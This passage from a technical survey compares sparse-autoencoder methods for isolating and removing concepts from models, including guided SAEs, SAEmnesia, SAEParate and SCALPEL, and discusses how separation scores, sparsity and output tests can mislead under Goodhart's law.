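A developer who isn't satisfied with the separation at any layer can try to improve it. The option that takes the least work is to choose different latents in the same SAE. The developer can also train a new SAE that keeps the concepts apart, or train the model itself to do so.

Choosing latents changes neither the model nor the SAE, so it can't help if every latent that represents Harry Potter also represents other fiction. There are also about $10^{66}$ ways to pick 20 latents out of 16,384, which is why methods such as SAUCE score latents one at a time. Training a new SAE can produce latents that didn't exist before, but it can't separate concepts that the model represents identically. Training the model differently might separate them, but it would take much more compute, and only someone who controls the model's training could do it.

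### Smooth substitutes for overlap

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each step calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Jaccard overlap gives no such direction, because it counts latents. If a shared latent's activation falls from 4 to 3.9, it is still active and the count stays the same. The count changes only when an activation crosses the cut-off, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Choosing the $k$ highest-scoring latents has the same problem, since a tiny change in the scores normally leaves the list unchanged.

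A maximum has a gradient, but only for the latent that currently has the highest value. Training an SAE to raise the layer score of Lei and colleagues, for example, would improve one latent's ratio and leave the others entangled.

A smooth substitute uses the strength of each activation instead of asking whether the latent is active. If $z(a)$ and $z(b)$ list the activations of all the latents on two passages, one substitute for their overlap is the cosine similarity

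$$s(a,b) = \frac{z(a) \cdot z(b)}{\|z(a)\|\,\|z(b)\|}$$

Activations in most SAEs are never negative, so this similarity lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only when the passages share no active latents. For the mean activations in the earlier example, it is 0.50 at layer P and 0.23 at layer Q. If the shared latent at P is lowered from 4 to 3.9 on the retain set, the Jaccard overlap stays at 1/3, but the similarity falls from 0.500 to 0.494, which is enough of a change for gradient descent to use.

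A loss that only penalised similarity could be minimised by switching latents off, which would make the SAE useless. The methods below therefore add a separation term to the ordinary loss, which penalises reconstruction error. That error would be large if every latent were off, because the SAE could output only a constant.

### Tying a latent to each label

The guided SAE of Härle and colleagues reserves one latent for each labelled concept. A sigmoid function keeps its activation $f_i$ between 0 and 1. If $y_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the added loss for $C$ concepts is

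$$L_c = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left[y_i \log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\right]$$

The loss is low when the latent is fully active on its own concept and inactive otherwise. Härle and colleagues add it to the reconstruction error and train on the sum.

They trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B with labels for toxic text, Shakespearean style and 24 types of personal information, such as names and telephone numbers. They compared these with an SAE trained in the same way but without $L_c$. The table gives the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which measures how well a single latent captures a concept, and the success rate of steering. Success is the average of two ratings, one for the intended change in the concept and one for grammar and coherence.

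| Concept | FMS, ordinary SAE | FMS, guided SAE | Success, no steering | Success, ordinary SAE | Success, guided SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Personal information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The FMS roughly doubled on average, from 0.27 to 0.52. The benefit of steering over the unsteered model also grew considerably, from 0.06 for each concept with the ordinary SAE to between 0.09 and 0.14 with the guided SAE. Some of that benefit is available without an SAE. DiffVec, which computes a steering vector directly from labelled data, scored 0.97 for toxicity and 0.66 for Shakespearean style, but only 0.42 for personal information.

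On average, the best latent for a concept had an accuracy of 0.86 in the guided SAE and 0.70 in the ordinary one. The reported scores imply that the next best latent in the guided SAE still had an accuracy of about 0.71. Training seems to have added a good detector for each concept without removing the concept from the other latents. The guided latent is therefore fine for strengthening a concept, but a developer who ablated only that latent might leave much of the concept in place.

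The measure of success here doesn't include effects on unrelated concepts, so the results don't show that the steering is selective. All 26 evaluated concepts also had labels during training.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, applied a similar idea to removing objects from images made by Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started from a finished SAE and computed the contrast score used in SAUCE for 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. They assigned each concept to its highest-scoring latent, then trained the SAE further. Recomputing the score at every step would require the whole dataset, so they used a proxy that rewards the assigned latent for being active:

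$$L_{CA} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|T_b|}\sum_{c \in T_b}-\log \sigma(v_{c,b})$$

Here $T_b$ is the set of concepts present in training example $b$, $B$ is the number of examples, $v_{c,b}$ is the value of the latent for concept $c$ before the TopK step, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Unlike the guided SAE's loss, this loss doesn't penalise a latent for firing when its concept is absent. A general sparsity penalty discourages that, and another term penalises correlation between latents for objects and latents for styles. But no term specifically separates one object from another. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts, such as cats and dogs, still interfere.

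For flowers, the highest contrast score rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.0166 to 0.0404. The latent's share of the total activation was still only about four percentage points higher on flowers than on other images, though much of the remaining activation may represent style or background. A simple classifier that used only the top latent for each object recognised the objects nearly as well as one that used all the latents.

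To test removal, Cassano and colleagues used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark in which an image classifier checks whether the target has disappeared and whether other objects and styles remain recognisable. Their main comparison was with SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an ordinary SAE. The size of the improvement depends on which results for SAeUron one uses. Cassano and colleagues ran its published code themselves, while Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, used the figures from the original publication:

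| | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, run by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAeUron, original figures | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
| SalUn, which changes the model's weights | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |

The 9.22% improvement reported in the abstract of *SAEmnesia* is the difference in percentage points between the first and third rows. Against the original figures, the gap is only 1.55 points. In that comparison, SAEmnesia removes the target far more often but also does more damage to other objects and styles, which is hard to describe as better isolation. When Kim and colleagues trained SAeUron themselves, they got an average of 89.41%, close to the original result.

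With SAeUron, the hyperparameter search covers 7 strengths and 30 possible numbers of latents for each concept, or 210 combinations. SAEmnesia always uses one latent, so the search covers only the 7 strengths, which gives the claimed 96.67% reduction. This figure doesn't depend on the baseline's accuracy. The smaller search is useful when a developer has many concepts to remove, but the figure doesn't account for the further training that the SAE needs.

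Removing several concepts at once was harder. After nine objects were removed, SAEmnesia had a removal rate of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. However, only 60.9% of the retained content was still recognisable with SAEmnesia, compared with 48.4% with SAeUron. Giving every concept its own latent therefore didn't prevent side effects from accumulating.

Training does not prepare a latent for a concept that has no labels. For such a concept, Cassano and colleagues suggest computing the contrast score on new examples and using the latent with the highest score. They report that the method extends to held-out concepts, but choosing a latent this way is the same search one would do in an ordinary SAE.

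### Separating whole patterns of activation

Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, trains the SAE so that images of the same concept activate similar combinations of latents and images of different concepts activate different combinations. It does this without assigning a latent to each concept.

For each image, the method takes the latent activations at every position before the TopK step, so that latents outside the top $k$ can still receive a gradient. It averages them over the image, giving more weight to positions that the model's attention links to the words for the concept. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $u_i$ for image $i$. If $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same concept, the added loss for $N$ images is

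$$L_{LSC} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

This is a contrastive loss, which compares similarities within a concept to similarities between concepts. Suppose a batch contains only two cat images, with a similarity of 0.9, and one dog image. With $\tau = 0.07$, if the dog's similarity to the first cat is 0.8, that cat's loss is about 0.21. If it is 0.5, the loss is about 0.003. Training therefore concentrates on the concepts that are hardest to tell apart, such as Hogwarts and Narnia, while pairs that are already far apart contribute little.

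Kim and colleagues also gave the encoder an additional layer, so that it could rearrange the activations more freely. They used the same benchmark, training prompts and part of the image model as SAeUron. They used the contrast score to choose latents for each object and counted how many appeared on more than one object's list. With SAEParate, the overlap fell to zero.

This means only that no latent was on two lists. A latent on the cat list could still fire weakly on dogs. The lists were also very short, which made them less likely to overlap by chance. The main removal tests used one to four latents per object, out of 20,480 in the SAE.

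The intervention improved as well. SAEParate removed the target object in 95.20% of cases, compared with 78.82% in the original SAeUron results, and kept other objects and styles about as well as SAeUron did. Its average across the three measures was 95.12%. SAeUron still did worse when trained for the same number of epochs.

A harder test was to remove one combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in the cartoon style. For this task, the loss gave four times the normal weight to examples that shared only the object or only the style with the target. SAEParate averaged 94.52% on the four measures, SAeUron 56.93%, and SalUn, the best of the other methods, 65.72%. SAEmnesia wasn't designed for combinations, and an adapted version averaged 51.59%. These results are the best evidence among these studies that training for separation can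 protect close neighbours of a concept, because the retain set was mostly neighbours.

Kim and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components, using an eighth of the training prompts. Their results make it possible to compare the change in a separation measure with the change in the intervention. The separation measure is the similarity between the average activation patterns of different objects, so lower values are better:

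| Version | Similarity between objects | Average removal and retention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.73 | 84.11% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.71 | 90.20% |
| Larger encoder only | 0.64 | 80.59% |
| SAEParate (both) | 0.06 | 95.18% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.30 | 89.28% |
| SAEParate with Matryoshka training | 0.02 | 94.99% |

Lower similarity goes with better intervention at the extremes, where the ordinary SAE has high similarity and a low average and SAEParate has the reverse. Between them, similarity is a poor guide to how well the intervention works. The contrastive loss alone improved the intervention by 6 points but hardly changed the similarity, while the larger encoder alone reduced the similarity but made the intervention worse. Adding Matryoshka training to SAEParate reduced the similarity further but did not improve the intervention. The plain Matryoshka SAE achieved nearly half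 of SAEParate's improvement without concept labels in training.

SAEParate has a clearer test on unseen concepts than the other methods. Kim and colleagues trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles and tried to remove the other 25. The removal rate was 72.60%, compared with 51.00% for SAeUron. But only 68.49% of images in the other unseen styles remained recognisable, barely more than SAeUron's 67.38%. For styles in the training data, SAEParate kept 98.35% recognisable. The separation made unseen styles easier to remove but did little to protect other unseen styles.

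A preliminary test on a newer image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, had a similar limitation. Removal improved from 43.3% to 71.7%, but retention of other objects fell from 70.8% to 60.3%.

### Targets that contribute little to reconstruction

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, offer an explanation of why ordinary SAEs do badly on narrow targets. Suppose an activation is the sum of one component for each concept. Let $E_j$ be the average squared length of the component for concept $j$, which they call its energy, and $C_j$ the fraction of that energy that the SAE captures. If the components and their reconstruction errors are uncorrelated, the reconstruction loss is

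$$L_{rec} = \sum_j E_j(1 - C_j)$$

The SAE gains most by capturing high-energy concepts, whether or not anyone wants to intervene on them. To estimate the imbalance, the researchers used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, and the fourth-to-last layer of a small Qwen model. They found the three directions along which ordinary background activations varied most, then removed them from the activations on the authors to be forgotten. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions that remained.

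If those figures represented two separate concepts, capturing another 0.3% of the background would reduce the loss as much as capturing the whole target. Real concepts are harder to separate, and Zehavi and colleagues use the formula to explain the incentive, not to prove that an SAE must miss the target. But the formula fits the Harry Potter case, where the general features of English fiction probably account for much more of the activation than the details of one series.

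Their method, SCALPEL, uses a contrastive loss to counter this incentive. It rewrites each author's information as biographies, questions, paraphrases and back-translations, so that the facts stay the same while the wording changes. Tokens about the same author should then have similar latent activations, and tokens about that author should differ from background text. For a token $i$, the loss is

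$$\ell(i) = -\log\frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-}$$

where $A_i^+$ is the sum of $\exp(s(i,j)/\tau)$ over other tokens about the same author and $A_i^-$ is the same sum over the contrasting tokens. The similarity $s$ is the cosine from above, with each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. SCALPEL also divides the latents into a common block for shared structure and a target block for what distinguishes the authors. Only latents in the target block are available for the intervention.

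After training, the method gives latent $q$ a selectivity score for author $a$:

$$s_q(a) = \frac{\mu_q(a)}{\mu_q(bg) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_q(a)$ is the latent's mean activation on text about the author and $\mu_q(bg)$ is its mean activation on background text, both multiplied by decoder length, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Lei and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to score layers.

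Zehavi and colleagues show that the same geometry improves both this score and the training loss. Since activations can't be negative, $\ell(i)$ is lowest when tokens about the same author have a similarity of 1 with each other and a similarity of 0 with background tokens, which means they share no active latents with the background. Any latent that fires on the author is then inactive on the background, so the denominator of the score shrinks to $\epsilon$ and the score becomes very large. A rise in the score therefore partly reflects how well training minimised the loss, which makes it weaker as independent evidence of isolation.

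The results for Qwen show how the measures and the intervention changed. The similarity gap is the average similarity between tokens about the same author minus their similarity to background text. The margin comes from the runs in which the researchers tuned each method. It is the average probability that the model gives to correct answers on two sets of other questions, minus the probability on the questions to be forgotten:

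| SAE | Similarity gap | Mean score of the top five latents | Best margin in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.01 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
| Contrastive, one block | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.528 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.43 | 24.5 | 0.526 |

Adding the contrastive loss improved both the measures and the intervention. Splitting the latents into two blocks then multiplied the selectivity score by six, but the margin didn't improve. The margin may already have been near its ceiling, because RMU and Gradient Difference, which change the model's weights, reached 0.531 and 0.509. In the final comparison on three model families, with five runs each, SCALPEL was competitive with those two methods and much better than the ordinary SAE.

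The score did help choose latents within SCALPEL. Zehavi and colleagues took the five highest-scoring latents for each of ten authors and tested them one at a time at different strengths. Latents with higher scores generally preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept for the same amount of forgetting. The researchers attribute the exceptions to the direction of the decoder vector, which the score ignores because it uses only the vector's length.

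They also prove a limit on how far the intervention moves background activations. If every chosen latent has a score of at least $s_{min}$ and the intervention subtracts its contribution with strength $\alpha$, the average size of the background change is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{s_{min}}\sum_q \mu_q(a)$$

With a minimum score of 10 and a strength of 1, this limit is a tenth of the chosen latents' total activation on the target. It applies to the average, so a particular passage could change much more. It also covers only one layer and doesn't limit the effect on the model's answers.

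The loss contrasts the target authors with the background but not with one another, and several ended up sharing latents. Sharing saves effort when the developer wants the model to forget all of them. If the request later narrows to one author, ablating a shared latent could also damage what the model knows about another. Removing an author who wasn't in the original request means retraining SCALPEL or adding a second intervention, and the study doesn't test unseen targets.

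### Reserving a place during the model's own training

All these methods start from a trained model, so they can only reorganise what it has already learned. Sparse Concept Anchoring instead reserves a place for a chosen concept during training, so the developer knows where to intervene without having to search for the concept afterwards.

So far, the evidence comes from a small autoencoder for colours. Colours are a convenient test because researchers know exactly how they relate to each other and can check whether removing red also changes orange. A language model would be much harder. Knowledge of Harry Potter involves characters, places, plots and phrases, and the model may represent them at many layers and tokens. Reserving a direction for red doesn't show that one place in a language model could hold all of that, or that the rest of the model would depend on that place. The approach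 also can't be used for a concept nobody thought of before training, or for a model that already exists.

### Labels, training time and layers

Labels can be easy to get when researchers generate the data themselves. Cassano and colleagues took theirs from the prompts for the images, but ordinary text has no such prompts. If no labels are available for individual tokens, Härle and colleagues give every token the label of its passage, so even "the" is labelled toxic in a toxic comment. They expect such errors to average out over many examples, but note that labelled data may be scarce and that supervising many concepts soon becomes impractical. The largest set of concepts in these studies is the 70 in SAEmnesia, and Cassano and colleagues warn that assigning one latent to each concept might not work for 20,000 or more.

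Coarser labels may be enough to remove one concept. Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate to remove golden retrievers using only two labels, one for golden retrievers and one for 13 other breeds. It removed golden retrievers from every test image and kept 77.2% of the images of other breeds recognisable, compared with 75.0% and 33.1% for SAeUron. By analogy, a developer could label passages as Harry Potter or other fiction without naming each retained series. But nearly a quarter of the images of other breeds were no longer recognisable, even though those breeds were in the training data.

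Training also takes time and can make the SAE's reconstructions less accurate. In SAEParate, the SAE for objects took about 46 hours to train on one high-end graphics card, and the SAE for combinations took about 69. In a smaller comparison, the share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 17.2% to 21.7%, although the generated images matched their prompts about as well as before.

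These costs matter for choosing a layer because each layer needs its own SAE. At 46 hours each, SAEs for all 26 layers of a model such as Gemma-2-2B would take about 1,200 hours to train. This is probably why none of the studies compares layers broadly. Cassano and colleagues used a part of the image model that earlier work had linked to objects, and Zehavi and colleagues used a fixed layer, the fourth from the end, without claiming it was best. Kim and colleagues tried two neighbouring blocks for combinations, and SAEParate did better than SAeUron at both. For the newer image model, they chose block 8 of 24 using a probe that measured how well the objects could be told apart, but they didn't test the intervention at other blocks.

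A developer would therefore have to shortlist layers with ordinary SAEs and train supervised ones at only two or three of them. The ranking may then change, because a layer where an ordinary SAE merges Hogwarts with Narnia may still contain enough information for a supervised SAE to separate them. It would also be sensible to leave one related series, such as Narnia, out of the training labels and use it only for testing, since SAEParate's results on unseen styles suggest that protection may not extend to series outside the training data.

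## What goes wrong when the measure becomes the target?

Training an SAE to raise a separation score and picking the highest-scoring of 26 layers both favour anything that produces a high score, whether or not it helps isolate the concept. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

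*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it becomes the target. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for large measurement error. In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at extreme values. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. It matters least here, although the publisher of an SAE could tune the SAE for a benchmark that developers rely on.

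### Why the best-looking layer disappoints

Suppose a layer's measured score $M$ is its true score $G$ plus an error $E$. Let the true scores and errors of 26 layers be independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The measured scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 26 independent normal values is on average 1.98 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured score will on average be about $1.98 \times 1.41 = 2.8$ above the mean.

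Only half of the variance comes from real differences between layers, so on average only half of that lead is real. If the mean is 0 and the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \frac{M}{1+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the chosen layer is truly about 1.4 above average. The same calculation for other error sizes gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the error | Measured score of the chosen layer | True score of the chosen layer |
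|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.45 (mean of five runs with an error of 1) | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

As the test gets noisier, the top-scoring candidate's measured score rises while its true score falls. But even with an error of 2, choosing by the measured score beats choosing at random, which would give a true score of 0 on average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to deal with, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The formula above is that correction. If every layer has the same error, the correction lowers the developer's expectations without changing the ranking, but it can change the choice of layer if the errors differ. A layer with a score of 3 and an error of 2 has an expected true score of 0.6, while a layer with a score of 2 and an error of 1 has an expected true score of 1.0, so the second layer is the better choice.

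The assumption of independence is too simple because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. The 26 layers therefore amount to fewer than 26 distinct candidates, which reduces both the inflation and the benefit of searching. But a developer who scores each layer by its best latent searches over far more than 26 candidates. Among 16,384 latents whose scores are pure noise, the highest score will on average be about 4 standard deviations above the mean.

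The damage also depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the weak form of the law, optimising the measure too far doesn't help the goal, and in the strong form it harms the goal. The problem is worse when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large errors aren't especially rare. Ratio scores, such as the one Lei and colleagues used to choose layers, are prone to such errors because their denominators can be almost zero. If a few layers contain a latent with an extreme ratio by accident, one of those layers will be chosen for that reason.

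### Latents that score well but control little

Repeating a test reduces random error, but some latents score highly every time and are still useless. Consider three latents and a set of 2,000 passages, half from Harry Potter and half from other fiction. Purity is the share of a latent's active passages that are from Harry Potter, and coverage is the share of Harry Potter passages on which it is active:

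| Latent | Active on Harry Potter | Active on other fiction | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Harry Potter latent | 900 | 90 | 91% | 90% |
| Detector for the word "Hufflepuff" | 40 | 0 | 100% | 4% |
| Latent that fires once | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

Choosing by purity would mean rejecting the only latent that could remove much of the concept. Ablating either of the others doesn't affect other fiction, mostly because it has almost no effect at all. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because higher purity probably means better isolation among latents that fire often, but the highest purity values belong to latents that hardly ever fire.

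Splitting can raise purity in the same way. Suppose a wider SAE replaces the general latent with ten specific ones, each active on a different 90 of the 900 Harry Potter passages. One of them, for magic spells, is also active on all 90 passages from other fiction. Its purity is 50%, but the other nine are 100% pure, so the average rises from 91% to 95%. If the developer ablates the single purest latent, the intervention reaches 9% of the Harry Potter passages instead of 90%. Ablating all ten has the same reach and side effects as ablating the original latent.

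Splitting isn't bad in itself. Ablating the nine pure latents affects 81% of the Harry Potter passages and no other fiction, which may be better than anything the narrower SAE allowed. But it is a mistake to treat the higher average purity as an improvement without counting how many latents the intervention needs.

Real SAEs show the same trade-off between purity and coverage. Chanin and colleagues looked in the Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that detect a word's first letter. Latents in sparser SAEs tended to have higher purity but lower coverage than those in denser SAEs. Choosing SAEs by purity would therefore favour sparse ones, whether or not they capture more of the concept.

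Some tests are so easy that an SAE can do well just by detecting particular words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this is true of the biographies task, in which researchers validated SHIFT by using it to remove gender from a classifier of professions. An SAE whose latents only detected specific tokens would, it argues, have done well. That is plausible, since a biography usually reveals the person's gender through words such as "he" and "her". Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that an SAE could isolate a concept that has no such giveaway words.

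A score that combines purity and coverage excludes the most obvious degenerate latents. One option is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.90 for the general Harry Potter latent and 0.08 for the Hufflepuff detector. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used F1 to choose latents for each class in image classifiers, then checked them by ablation. Ablating 20 latents for birds or 40 for petrol pumps reduced accuracy on the target class by 83 to 99 percentage points at the three layers tested, and changed accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point. Each classifier had only ten classes, which makes it easier to isolate one than in a language model. The ablation is still important because F1 depends only on when a latent fires.

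### How sparsity rewards absorption

Sparsity is the best-documented case of a proxy that fails when optimised. Researchers train SAEs to use few latents, hoping that each will match a concept, but when one concept implies another, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption.

In their proof, Chanin and colleagues represent the degree of absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For example, magic could be the general concept and Hogwarts the specific one, with every token about Hogwarts also being about magic. Their directions, $f_M$ and $f_H$, are perpendicular and have length 1. The magic latent detects $f_M - \delta f_H$ and adds $f_M$ to the reconstruction. The Hogwarts latent detects $f_H$ and adds $f_H + \delta f_M$.

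On a token about magic alone, only the magic latent fires, with activation 1. On a Hogwarts token, the magic latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the Hogwarts latent at 1. The reconstruction there is

$$(1-\delta) f_M + (f_H + \delta f_M) = f_M + f_H$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore gives training no reason to prefer separate concepts. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that a token involves both concepts and $p_{10}$ the probability that it involves only magic, the expected total activation is

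$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so absorption always lowers the penalty. For example, suppose 4% of tokens are about Hogwarts and another 6% are about magic elsewhere:

| Degree of absorption, $\delta$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activation (sparsity penalty) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Activation that Hogwarts tokens share with other magic | 50% | 33% | 0% |
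| Magic removed by ablating the magic latent | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The penalty falls by more than a quarter, while the magic latent no longer controls two-fifths of the magic. Weighting each activation by the length of its decoder direction, as some training losses do, makes this reduction smaller, but the penalty still falls to about 0.117 at full absorption.

The middle row is more worrying for comparing layers because the shared activation mass also improves. With full absorption, the Hogwarts latent's direction contains the whole direction for magic, but the two concepts look perfectly separate because Hogwarts tokens and other magical tokens activate entirely different latents. Ablating the Hogwarts latent removes both the school and magic from Hogwarts passages, while leaving other fiction alone. A layer could therefore show the least overlap because its SAE has absorbed more.

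Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using two different designs. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces them. For example, in a toy SAE where the specific concept occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. The real-model evidence is limited to first letters, which are convenient to test because the correct answer is always known. Absorption may be more or less common for concepts such as magic.

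Karvonen and colleagues found that progress on common proxies often came with more absorption. In wider SAEs, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved but absorption got worse, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design. At the same width, Gated SAEs reconstructed the model's behaviour better than p-annealing SAEs, whose sparsity penalty changes during training, but p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption.

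A small number of active latents would be a good sign if it came from finding the right concepts, but training can also reduce the number by merging concepts, which doesn't serve the goal. This failure fits Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant of Goodhart's law well.

### A silent concept may still be present

Tests of the model's output can fail in a similar way. If the target is to stop the model from producing a concept, the easiest way to meet it may be to hide the concept instead of removing it.

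*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, September 2026) studied the difference in a very small autoencoder. Unlike an SAE, this autoencoder compresses its input. It turns 16 features into a hidden vector of 4 numbers, then tries to reconstruct all 16. In the main experiment, the researchers gave features A and B exactly opposite directions in the hidden vector, so that both lay on one line. They then tried to silence B while keeping A.

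They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 30 models, the results were:

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Reconstruction error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction from the hidden vector | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Train only B's output to stay silent | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

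Removing the direction more than doubled the error for A, because A uses the same line. Silencing the output suppressed B just as well and had no effect on A. A developer who judged the two methods by the target output and the side effects would prefer silencing. The more entangled two concepts are, the more this comparison favours hiding a concept over removing it.

The information about B was still in the hidden vector. B's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b)$, where $s$ is a score computed from the hidden vector and $b$ is the bias, a fixed offset. Suppose $s$ is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of $-1$, both outputs are zero. With a bias of $-0.2$, they are 0.4 and 0, so the two cases can be told apart again. In 100 trained models, restoring only this bias to its value before the suppression raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was partial,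 since the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when the threshold allowed about 1% false alarms.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a patch that only appeared to restore the concept. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the score made B's output much larger. But the output was larger still for A, and it averaged 0.766 even on empty input. The AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance. Showing that a concept has come back therefore requires testing inputs where it is absent as well as finding a larger output where it is present.

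When the researchers let the encoder change during suppression, the signal for B became weak and fragile rather than just hidden, but it didn't disappear completely. Restoring the bias no longer worked, with an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so neither test detected B. A more flexible classifier still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931, though adding a little noise to the hidden vector reduced this to chance. A developer relying on the linear probe would have missed the remaining signal.

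The toy model is useful because every contribution is known, but it has one hidden layer and artificial features. In a version with an additional layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC to only 0.538. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) provides some direct evidence from a language model, in an experiment on language-specific latents in Gemma 3. Ablating a single French latent suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning on MMLU intact. The paper concludes that such interventions change what the model tends to output but not its knowledge.

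Whether this counts as a success depends on the target. If a developer wants a chatbot to stop replying in French, ablating this latent is nearly ideal, and preserved comprehension is evidence of selectivity. But if the aim is to remove French altogether, preserved comprehension means that most of the concept is still there. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which abilities belong to the target. After an intervention to remove Harry Potter, for example, a model that never names Hogwarts might still be able to summarise a chapter or recognise a quotation. The experiment ablated only one latent, and others may carry comprehension, so it doesn't show that every SAE intervention is equally shallow.

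Methods that change a model's weights can have the same weakness. Jang and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and then tried to bring the forgotten class back. They shifted the chosen SAE latents towards their values in the original model by ten times the difference between the two models, which overshot those values, and then ran the remaining layers. Most methods failed this test. For instance, training with random labels reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but shifting the latents raised it to 100% at all three layers. Accuracy stayed at 0% for one method that resets whole layers.

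These restoration rates probably overstate how much the unlearned models retained, because the procedure copies information in from the original model. A high rate shows that the later layers can still turn that information into the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that the unlearned model's own activations still contained it. The model retrained without the birds also had a restored accuracy of over 95%, perhaps because it had learned about birds in earlier training on a much larger set of images, which the retraining was not designed to undo.

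### The case for imperfect measures

Developers still have good reason to use measures that take little compute, because testing every latent at every layer by intervention is rarely feasible. Testing 16,384 latents at each of 26 layers, at five strengths, would require about 2.1 million interventions. At ten seconds each, they would take about eight months on one machine, without testing any combinations. Developers have to narrow the search somehow, and without an imperfect score they would usually rely on habit or a guess.

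The arithmetic for 26 layers also supports using entanglement measures to choose a layer. Even if the measurement errors are as large as the real differences between layers, the chosen layer still has about 70% of the advantage that a perfect measure would provide. The main risk is trusting the winning layer's score, which later tests can correct.

Combining several imperfect measures can also improve the choice of layer. If two measures of the same quality have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging them raises the expected true score of the chosen layer from 1.4 to 1.6, and adding a third raises it to 1.7. Karvonen and colleagues argue more broadly that, because no ideal measure exists, it is better to use a range of different ones that together take no more than an hour or two per SAE.

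Checking one measure against another helps only if they fail in different ways. Sparsity and activation overlap both improve under absorption, so agreement between them doesn't help detect it. Combining an activation measure with an intervention is better, because a latent that rarely fires can have perfect purity but can't lower accuracy on many questions. Automated interpretability adds less than one might hope because it is only weakly linked to steering success.

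Karvonen and colleagues warn against combining different qualities into one total, because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide important trade-offs. A total would also give the developer a single number to optimise. It is safer to set a minimum for each quality and compare only the layers that meet all of them.

### Safeguards

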